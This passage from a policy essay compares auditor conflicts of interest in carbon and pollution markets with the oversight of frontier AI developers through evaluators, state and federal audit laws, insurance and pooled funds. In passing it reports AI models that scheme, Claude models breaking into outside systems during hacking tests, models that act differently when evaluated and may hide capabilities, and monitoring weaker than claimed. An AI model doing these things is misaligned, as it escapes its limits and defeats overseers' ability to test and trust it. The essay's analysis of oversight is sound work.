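Another option is for the developer to pay the crediting program, which then pays the auditor. The developer can then no longer withhold the money or bargain the price down until the auditor has to cut corners. However, if the developer still chooses the auditor, the auditor still has to please the developer to get more work. The auditor may also continue to favour the developer even when someone else pays. In the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, agents paid a fixed fee still favoured the side they represented.

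If the program also chooses the auditor, it becomes the auditor's client. That is an improvement if the program mainly wants to protect its reputation. But a program that wants to grow, or that earns a fee on every credit, may prefer auditors who approve projects quickly. Auditors might then have even more reason to be lenient than they do today, because an auditor who displeased the program could lose all its work there rather than one developer's business. A program could reduce this risk by letting software assign the auditors, as Gujarat does, and by not charging per credit.

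### Isometric's buyer-paid model

Isometric, a registry for credits from projects that remove carbon dioxide from the air, charges credit buyers a flat verification fee based on the size of their order, regardless of how many credits it issues (Isometric). The fee varies by project type because some types are harder to verify. The company says it selects and pays the outside verifiers itself.

If a buyer orders 10,000 tonnes and the verifier confirms only 7,000, a registry that charges $10 per credit issued would lose $30,000 in fees by accepting the result, while Isometric's fee would stay the same. Isometric blames over-crediting on older registries that took money from suppliers and earned more by issuing more credits. Verra's conflict of interest fits this description, but much of the over-crediting came from errors in the rules, which changing who pays would not have corrected.

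Isometric still benefits from growth. More and larger orders bring in more fees, and buyers can place orders only if enough suppliers pass verification. The company has raised $50 million in a funding round backed by Intercontinental Exchange, a large exchange operator, and its investors presumably expect it to grow. *Pricing at Isometric* (May 2025) explains that the company works directly for buyers to reduce the conflicts of interest in the older model. This arrangement makes sense if its buyers want real removals. A buyer who only wanted cheap credits to cite in a report would have little reason to pay for strict verification, and the research on public companies found many such buyers in the wider market.

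### Back-checks

Back-checks make it more likely that someone will discover a false report. In the earlier example, the auditor gained by approving a bad project unless the chance of exposure was above 5%. If another firm repeats one audit in five and always finds the problem, the chance of exposure is 20%, and the auditor no longer gains by approving the project. If the second firm finds only a quarter of such problems, the chance falls to 5%.

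The second firm therefore has to be competent and independent. The engineering colleges in Gujarat normally audited a more polluting class of factory, so they didn't compete for clients with the auditors they checked. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers and auditors could still start to collude over a longer period.

In carbon markets, back-checks would work best for facts that a second visitor can verify, such as whether a household uses its new stove. A program could pay auditors for accuracy on such questions. Back-checks would do little to catch inflated baselines, because two auditors who apply the same permissive methodology would probably approve the same figure.

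Back-checks also do little about unconscious bias unless auditors learn about their errors. An auditor who believes a generous estimate has no reason to fear a back-check. Telling auditors how often their readings are too favourable could correct this bias. The researchers in Gujarat gave auditors this feedback when they used the first year's readings to show how accuracy would be scored.

### Auditor liability

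Making auditors pay for the harm caused by bad approvals has little effect if they are unlikely to be caught. Under Gujarat's old system, an auditor caught filing an inaccurate report could lose its certification and have its reports for other factories declared void. Auditors still falsified readings, and because so little was checked, they had little reason to expect punishment.

Liability works better against false statements than against poor judgement. An auditor who never visited a site can't easily defend a report describing a visit, but one who accepted an optimistic baseline can point to the methodology that allowed it. Nor can liability stop clients from choosing auditors who are sincerely lenient, or make auditors notice their own unconscious bias.

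Participants in the ICVCM working group on auditors pointed out that the gap between an auditor's potential loss and its fee is especially large for projects covering a whole state or province. Insurance could keep auditors in the market, but it would weaken the deterrent unless insurers charged careless firms more.

### Shortages, expertise and cost

One objection to all of these reforms is that there are too few carbon auditors. If only two firms are qualified to audit a type of project in a country, choosing between them at random changes little, and a rotation rule leaves the developer no choice. Back-checks would also take auditors away from first audits.

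Gujarat's experience suggests that better pay can ease a shortage of auditors. More auditors volunteered for the reformed system than the researchers needed, probably because it paid better than most factories did. The researchers then assigned factories to each firm in proportion to its number of certified teams. A carbon program could divide projects the same way among firms qualified for the sector, although higher fees won't immediately increase the number of auditors who understand tropical forests.

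Changing auditors frequently also wastes expertise. An auditor who has spent months learning how a project measures its trees may notice something in the third year that a newcomer would miss. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where learning about the client is expensive. Assigning an auditor at random for three years, then drawing again, would keep some of this knowledge without letting the client choose.

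The reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively valued the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. In carbon markets, if an audit costs $50,000 and covers 100,000 credits, repeating one audit in five at the same price would add an average of 10 cents per credit. That is a small part of the price of a good credit but could be significant for the cheapest ones.

Free-riding is the harder problem because each buyer would rather let others pay for stricter checks. A program that introduced random assignment on its own could lose developers to programs that still let them choose their auditors. Factories in Gujarat could not move to a more lenient regulator, and the Board could close them or cut off their water and electricity if they didn't submit an audit. Even so, about 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted none in a given year. Voluntary programs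 can't impose comparable penalties, so these reforms are more likely to last if governments require them or if several large programs adopt them together.

### The Integrity Council's position

Recommendation 8.9 of the ICVCM working group's 2026 report would stop an auditor, or a company affiliated with it, from both advising and auditing the same client. It would also require auditors to screen for family, business and past professional ties, and to decline work if they could not reduce bias, or the appearance of it, to an acceptable level.

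Under the recommendation on fees, the developer would still pay the auditor. Auditors would declare that no part of their fee depends on a positive opinion, and would collect much of the fee before giving their opinion. If an auditor charges $50,000 and receives $40,000 in advance, a disappointed developer can withhold only $10,000. But the developer can still hire someone else next time, which in the earlier example would cost the auditor $200,000 in future profit. Some participants recognised the limits of advance payment and suggested that a neutral third party control the money.

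The group proposed guidance or requirements to cap how many audits in a row a firm can do for the same project, developer or owner. It also wanted individual auditors to rotate, and extra impartiality checks where repeat work was unavoidable.

The group noted the option of having crediting programs pay auditors directly but did not recommend it. Participants thought it could simplify contracts, make timelines more predictable and improve perceptions of impartiality. But they warned that programs might adopt it selectively to suit their own incentives, and that changing the payer would not by itself remove conflicts of interest. They thought either payment model could work with strong oversight.

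They also opposed fixed fees, because a price that covers a simple audit may be too low for a complex one. This is a reasonable objection to a single price for all carbon projects, but it doesn't apply to a program that sets different prices for different kinds of work. Separately, recommendation 8.8 would have programs publish the number of auditor days they expect a project to need, which would make it easier to spot an audit too cheap to be thorough.

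The group was right that changing who pays the auditor is not enough, and the results from Gujarat support that view. But the recommendations would still let developers choose their auditors, which the audited companies in the only large experiment on the question could not do.

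## How frontier AI developers are audited today

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also choose most of the outsiders who check their work. Some of these outsiders run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Others review a developer's written claims about the risks of its models. Neither group issues certificates. Audits like those in forestry, which compare an organisation with written requirements, are only beginning.

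### Who evaluates the models

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit. Donors fund it, and it has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. SecureBio focuses on biological risks.

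Governments also test models. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested models before developers released them and drew on those tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taxpayers fund the institute, but it relies on developers for early access.

Developers also use commercial firms, which normally work for a fee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the security firm Irregular and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture also announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers.

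An outside firm can also be involved in the incidents it investigates. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic halted all its tests of models' hacking abilities after finding signs that models under test might have reached the internet. Irregular, an outside firm involved in the incidents, began its own investigation, so it was examining its own role as well as a partner's tests. Anthropic said it would tighten controls over test environments run by third parties.

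An evaluator needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, no matter who pays. The widest exercise so far was a pilot in February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

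### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section of the August 2026 report concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

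METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review relatively lightweight. A comparable forest audit would rely on the company's account of its forests, without a visit to any of them. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than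 the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that argument no longer holds once the developer trains a more capable one. A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would have left out this limitation.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed if it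 had seen only Anthropic's report.

These reviews are also not fully separate from the developer's work. For an earlier review, METR (2025) received drafts of Anthropic's report and asked for more evidence, and both organisations revised their texts several times as a result. This probably improved Anthropic's report, but it also meant that METR was reviewing a document it had helped to shape.

### More access, more redactions

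Anthropic changed the terms in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

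METR published two assessments on 5 November after seeing extensive non-public data. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed in it that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe, at least in general terms, the important evidence it had to leave out.

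In the other assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted nothing from a review it could have vetoed, but it redacted a great deal from one produced with much deeper access. A reviewer who sees more secrets has more to redact, so the absence of a veto does not guarantee that outsiders can check an evaluator's reasoning. The redactions mattered in this case because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

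Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders could then tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to developers. She also doubts that "auditing" is the right word for most current work, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She thinks evaluators should investigate the open questions instead of only checking the claims companies choose to make.

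### Whether METR is independent

Anthropic's definition of independence requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has a strong case for financial independence but a weaker one for operational independence, because its embedded team works in Anthropic's offices and uses Anthropic's equipment.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

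METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. The objection that METR lacks authority over Anthropic remains. Anthropic has compared the arrangement with the government examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its examiner home. In May, October and November, METR agreed that the risk was low. Because so much of the evidence is secret, readers can't easily tell whether the risk really was low or personal ties had made METR lenient.

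Anthropic set itself a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

### The Illinois audit mandate

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

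The developer hires the auditor. SB 315 bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the audit's results. An audit firm could not, for example, own shares in the developer or receive a bonus for a favourable report. The developer could still hire a different firm the next year.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a national system with two kinds of audit. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sort their developers by revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. To be "very large", a developer must have both revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

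The bill would require every large developer to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed that framework. Its audit terms match those in Illinois. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the results. The bill doesn't define a financial interest, but that can't include the audit fee, because the bill's next sentence allows the developer to pay the auditor.

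The auditor would report on the developer's internal controls, any departures from the framework, and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The developer would have to give the auditor access to unredacted material, but could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy.

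This first audit has the same limit as a VVB's opinion on a carbon project, since a developer could comply fully with a weak framework. The bill partly addresses this by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether the framework and their safeguards were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which requires far more judgement than checking compliance does.

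| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, among licensed IVOs |
| How often | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Financial interest in each other | Barred | Barred | Left to regulations on conflicts of interest |
| Payment tied to results | Barred | Barred | Left to regulations on conflicts of interest |

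To get a licence, an IVO would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The regulations would also have to require it to report its funding sources. The bill explicitly bans payment tied to results only in its section on compliance audits. The Under Secretary could add a similar ban for IVOs, and would have good reason to, since their work involves more judgement than compliance audits do.

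### Who sees an IVO's report first

An IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not persuade it to soften a completed report before the government saw it. The two might still discuss the findings while the IVO was writing.

Suppose that on 1 March an IVO submits a report recommending better monitoring of a model. The developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March, the developer must send the government a response that includes this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

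State and federal officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would decide whether the bill allowed the redaction. In Anthropic's arrangement with METR, Anthropic decides whether a redaction is allowed. The bill would also require the IVO to describe any important limits on its access, so readers would at least know what it could not examine.

If new information undermined an earlier favourable report, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplement. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

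### Licences, lawsuits and the IVO market

The main threat to a careless IVO would be losing its licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An IVO could avoid this by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out, so IVOs would have a strong reason to record in writing any problems they find.

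Lawsuits would be a much weaker threat. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The injured person would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. As a matter of law, an IVO that had met its obligations and followed the applicable regulations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

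If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw and the model then carried out a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage but injured nobody, the victims could not recover anything from the IVO. The bill forbids knowing misrepresentation, so the IVO could lose its licence, but the civil fines in that part of the bill apply to developers. Some protection may be necessary to get firms to do the work, since a single catastrophe could cost many times what an IVO is worth, but that argument doesn't justify protecting IVOs that deliberately deceive.

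The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, study the IVO market every year. The office would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand, identify threats to their independence and recommend changes. If it found that IVOs had come to depend too heavily on developers, Congress would still have to act to fix the problem.

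### Where the bill stands

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. It had three Republican sponsors, including Obernolte, and three Democratic ones, and had made no further recorded progress by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

If passed, the bill could weaken the Illinois mandate before the first audits. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the sponsors. The summary cites the Illinois, New York and California laws as examples of such obligations.

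Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a reworked FRONTIER Act, tougher in some provisions and softer in others. He was not convinced it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

### Jurisdictions without a general audit mandate

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also disclose how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks and incident reports but no audits. Connecticut has only a pilot program.

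California also considered a voluntary system in SB 813, a failed bill under which the state would have approved private organisations to certify how developers manage risk. An early version offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, which would have given them a direct financial reason to find a certifier that would approve them. The FRONTIER Act gives legal protection to the IVO instead, so a favourable assessment would not protect the developer.

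The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, that developers can sign to show how they comply with its AI Act. Meta declined to sign. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety or society. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the requirement most in areas where few people have the expertise to test models.

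### Proposed independence rules

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed protections. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers and use standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor. People who move between developers and auditors would observe a cooling-off period. The paper also recommends exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, an idea that neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act adopts. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit institute to promote frontier AI audits.

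It also sets out four assurance levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at AAL-4 they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. METR's October review was based on one internal report, so it could not have provided AAL-4 assurance, however independent METR was.

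The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A common standard could help an evaluator refuse restrictive terms, because the developer would find it harder to get another member to accept them. An evaluator outside the group could still do so.

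## What carries over to auditing AI developers

The researchers who found bias in timber and carbon audits did not study AI. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025), Giles said of carbon markets that "the system itself makes independent reviews impossible". Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) recommends that someone other than the carbon project's developer assign the auditor. People who propose AI audits mostly argue from other cases, such as Enron, car crash tests and steam boilers. Applying the carbon audit findings to AI is therefore an inference, sounder for some audit questions than for others.

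### Selection, judgement and access

The client-pays model carries over most directly. Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its own auditor and could later replace it. A voluntary accord between the White House and large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, also calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter requirements.

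AI auditors also have wide room for judgement, for example about whether a safeguard is good enough. Accountants favoured the client in an experiment where the rules gave no clear answer, and there is no obvious reason why AI auditors would behave differently.

AI developers have influence even over evaluators they don't pay, because they control access. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its 2026 pilot with four developers. It let any of them withdraw silently and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. In the earlier model of the auditor's choice, V was the value of a client's future fees. For an evaluator funded by donations, V is the value of future access, and changing who pays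 the evaluator does not reduce it.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes the same criticism of AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence. He also objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary while the evaluation is under way. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that few people have the skills to audit AI and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers.

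### What makes AI harder to audit

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an auditor that specialises in them will have very few clients. If a firm has four clients paying equal fees and spends 80% of its revenue on staff and other costs it can't quickly cut, losing one client turns its profit into a loss.

Reputation also restrains such a firm less. In the earlier example, an auditor with 10 equal clients gained by approving a bad project if the chance of exposure was below about 5.6%. With four clients, the threshold rises to about 17%.

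A shortage of auditors could partly offset this. If only two firms can do the work, a developer unhappy with one can switch only to the other. New York's emissions-testing stations were slightly stricter where they had fewer competitors nearby. Nobody knows which effect would be larger in AI.

Auditors of catastrophic risk also get little feedback. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year when it is really 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% at the auditor's estimate and 90% at the true risk, so getting through those years safely would barely distinguish the two. Researchers could at least test the baselines for rainforest carbon credits afterwards against similar forest. Less severe AI incidents provide some evidence, but only if the developer notices and reports them.

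Outsiders caught many of the failures in timber and carbon without needing permission. They can do something similar with AI models that are on sale, much as Which? tested toilet paper bought from shops. But they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or see how the company's staff use and monitor it. An AI model, unlike a forest, may also behave differently when it is being audited. The AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

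### What makes AI easier to audit

AI developers can keep detailed records of what their models do, and an auditor can search these long after the event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such searches, made after Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the first search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

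A forest auditor has no comparable evidence once the stumps have rotted. But Anthropic ran these searches itself, partly with its own model, and the first search failed because the set of transcripts was incomplete. Auditors who check only the records they receive could make the same mistake as the auditors who never learned of Bakurov's other logging companies.

An AI developer may also suffer from its own failures. The developer of a carbon project profits from an inflated baseline unless someone exposes it, whereas an AI developer whose model is stolen loses one of its most valuable assets. Miles Brundage told Kahn that a listed AI company could face shareholder lawsuits if it had not hired auditors and its share price fell after something went wrong.

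This incentive is limited by how much a developer can lose. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so it might accept risks that the people bearing the rest would refuse.

### Which audit questions payment reform could help

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts, such as whether testers could break into a network, from analysing what the evidence implies about risk. He finds it odd that people conflate the two so often, because they require different skills. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor would probably improve the fact-finding more than the analysis.

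Payment reform should help with audits of whether a developer complied with a written framework, especially if someone repeats a share of the audits. For example, if a developer promised to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons before release, an auditor can compare the test logs with the release date, and a second auditor can repeat the check. This resembles checking for false data in carbon projects, where an independent auditor had the most to contribute. Payment reform won't help if the promise was too weak or the law asks for too little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

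**Security controls.** An auditor can hire people to try to break in. If one team has a 60% chance of finding a serious weakness, adding an equally capable team that works independently cuts the chance of missing it from 40% to 16%, though even good testers can't prove that a better attacker would fail. Payment reform should help here too, particularly if whoever chooses the testers also decides what they attack. A developer that sets the scope can leave out its weakest system, and customers may assume that a clean report covers every system.

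**Measured capabilities.** A second evaluator can run the same test on the same model, but will learn more from a success than from a failure. If a model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no successes. With 200 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. An evaluator who wants to please the developer has a reason to stop early, and so does one whose fee is too low. Payment reform could fix both problems, but it could not stop a model from hiding what it can do, which is a problem for the science of testing.

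**Whether the remaining risk is acceptable** is the question most like a carbon project's unmeasurable baseline. The auditor has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, then decide whether the benefits justify that risk. An auditor the developer didn't choose would probably lean less towards the developer's answer. But no back-check could show whether the auditor's answer was right, so nobody could pay auditors for accuracy the way the researchers did in Gujarat.

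As with baselines, better rules would probably help more. A government could say how much risk it will tolerate and require cautious assumptions where evidence is missing. Otherwise a developer with bad results may gain by withholding them. Suppose outsiders would estimate a 1% risk without seeing a company's internal tests, and the tests point to 3%. If the auditor makes its best guess, the company does better to keep the tests secret. Buck notes that if auditors mark companies down for secrecy, readers can no longer take the ratings at face value, and the company can dismiss the auditor as ignorant of how safe it is. He cites a website that rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, which led some Google DeepMind employees to consider the site less credible.

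### Competing licensed verifiers

The main proposals for AI differ in who would choose the assessor and where the money would come from.

| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Developer | Developer |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer chooses the insurer, which assesses the risk | Developer, through the premium |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Developers jointly |
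| Federal clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Participating developers, through fees |
| Direct government testing | Government | Taxpayers |

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which AI developers have to pay for oversight by private regulators that governments license and hold accountable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that joined and met a heightened standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Supporters argue that such bodies would understand the technology better than a government agency and could update their standards faster.

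The Institute for Law & AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, which gives verifiers a financial reason to lower their standards. Competition could make this worse, as it did among New York's emissions stations. Ball's version could increase the pressure on verifiers, because a developer would also lose its legal protection if its verifier refused a certificate.

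Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and proposes that the government authorise and oversee the private bodies to prevent one. This could work for compliance and security, where officials can repeat some of the checks and remove a verifier that missed obvious failures. It is less convincing for the remaining risk. If one verifier accepts a model that another rejects, officials may not be able to tell whether the first is too lenient or the second too cautious. If they wait for a disaster to find out, they will remove the lenient verifier too late to prevent it. With few verifiers in the market, officials would also face the difficulty the CDM had in suspending its largest auditors.

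### Compulsory insurance

LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, unlike an auditor, which collects its fee either way. If a policy pays out $10 billion after a disaster that has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, it costs the insurer an average of $50 million a year. An insurer that charged as though the chance were 0.1% would collect $10 million a year and lose an average of $40 million a year.

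Insurers may have more reason than their customers to invest in safety. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. Its owner pays for less protection than the residents of the street would together want, but a company that insures most of the street gets most of the benefit.

The strongest objection is that insurers can't price the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, and that another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist. Cyber insurance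 took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify such controls. These examples mostly concern businesses that use AI, and a catastrophe caused by a developer would be even harder to price.

Carpenter (2026) writes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks. This shows that insurers can produce a price without a long record of losses, but not that the price would be accurate. If the chance of a disaster is 0.5% a year, an insurer has about a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim, so managers who charged far too little would usually look successful. The insurer's loss is also capped at the policy limit, so a $10 billion policy gives it good reason to prevent a disaster but no financial reason to care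 whether the damage is $10 billion or $1 trillion.

Developers could also shop for insurers, much as companies shop for credit ratings, and the cheapest of several honest quotes would tend to be too low. In ordinary insurance, a company that underprices soon loses money on claims. That correction would be slow for catastrophes, so insurance replaces the auditor's conflict of interest, but the risk is still hard to measure. Insurance looks more useful for security, because an insurer could insist on break-in tests before offering cover, and a developer that needed insurance by law would have to let some insurer inspect its security.

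Alternatively, the government could set the price, so that developers couldn't shop for a lower one. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory program in which developers pay a risk-based fee for each training run, and suggests basing it on effective compute, a measure of the computing that went into the model. But if the fee depended on compute alone, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same amount of compute.

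Another proposal is a mutual insurer that the developers own together. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues that it would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly argues that developers should share liability for one another's catastrophic failures, which would give each a stake in its rivals' safety. It cites the mutuals that many of the largest US law firms have formed despite being competitors.

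AI developers understand the risks better than an outside insurer does, so a mutual insurer they owned would have less trouble judging those risks. But it would also have to discipline its own owners. FSC's member companies voted down earlier measures to track timber volumes, and AI developers could similarly vote for weak standards, particularly if they all underestimated the same risk. A mutual would be safer if people outside the industry held some of the votes.

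All these schemes depend on developers being liable for the harm. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays.

### A pooled fund for assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this at roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

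Paying assessors from a shared fund separates their income from any one developer's approval. If four companies contribute equally and one leaves because an assessor angered it, the fund loses a quarter of its money, but that assessor need not lose anything. The main weakness is that contributors could still put pressure on the fund, which might then prefer assessors who cause less trouble. Making contributions compulsory would largely answer this objection. Cooperation between competitors also raises antitrust concerns. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator with members from civil society would help address them.

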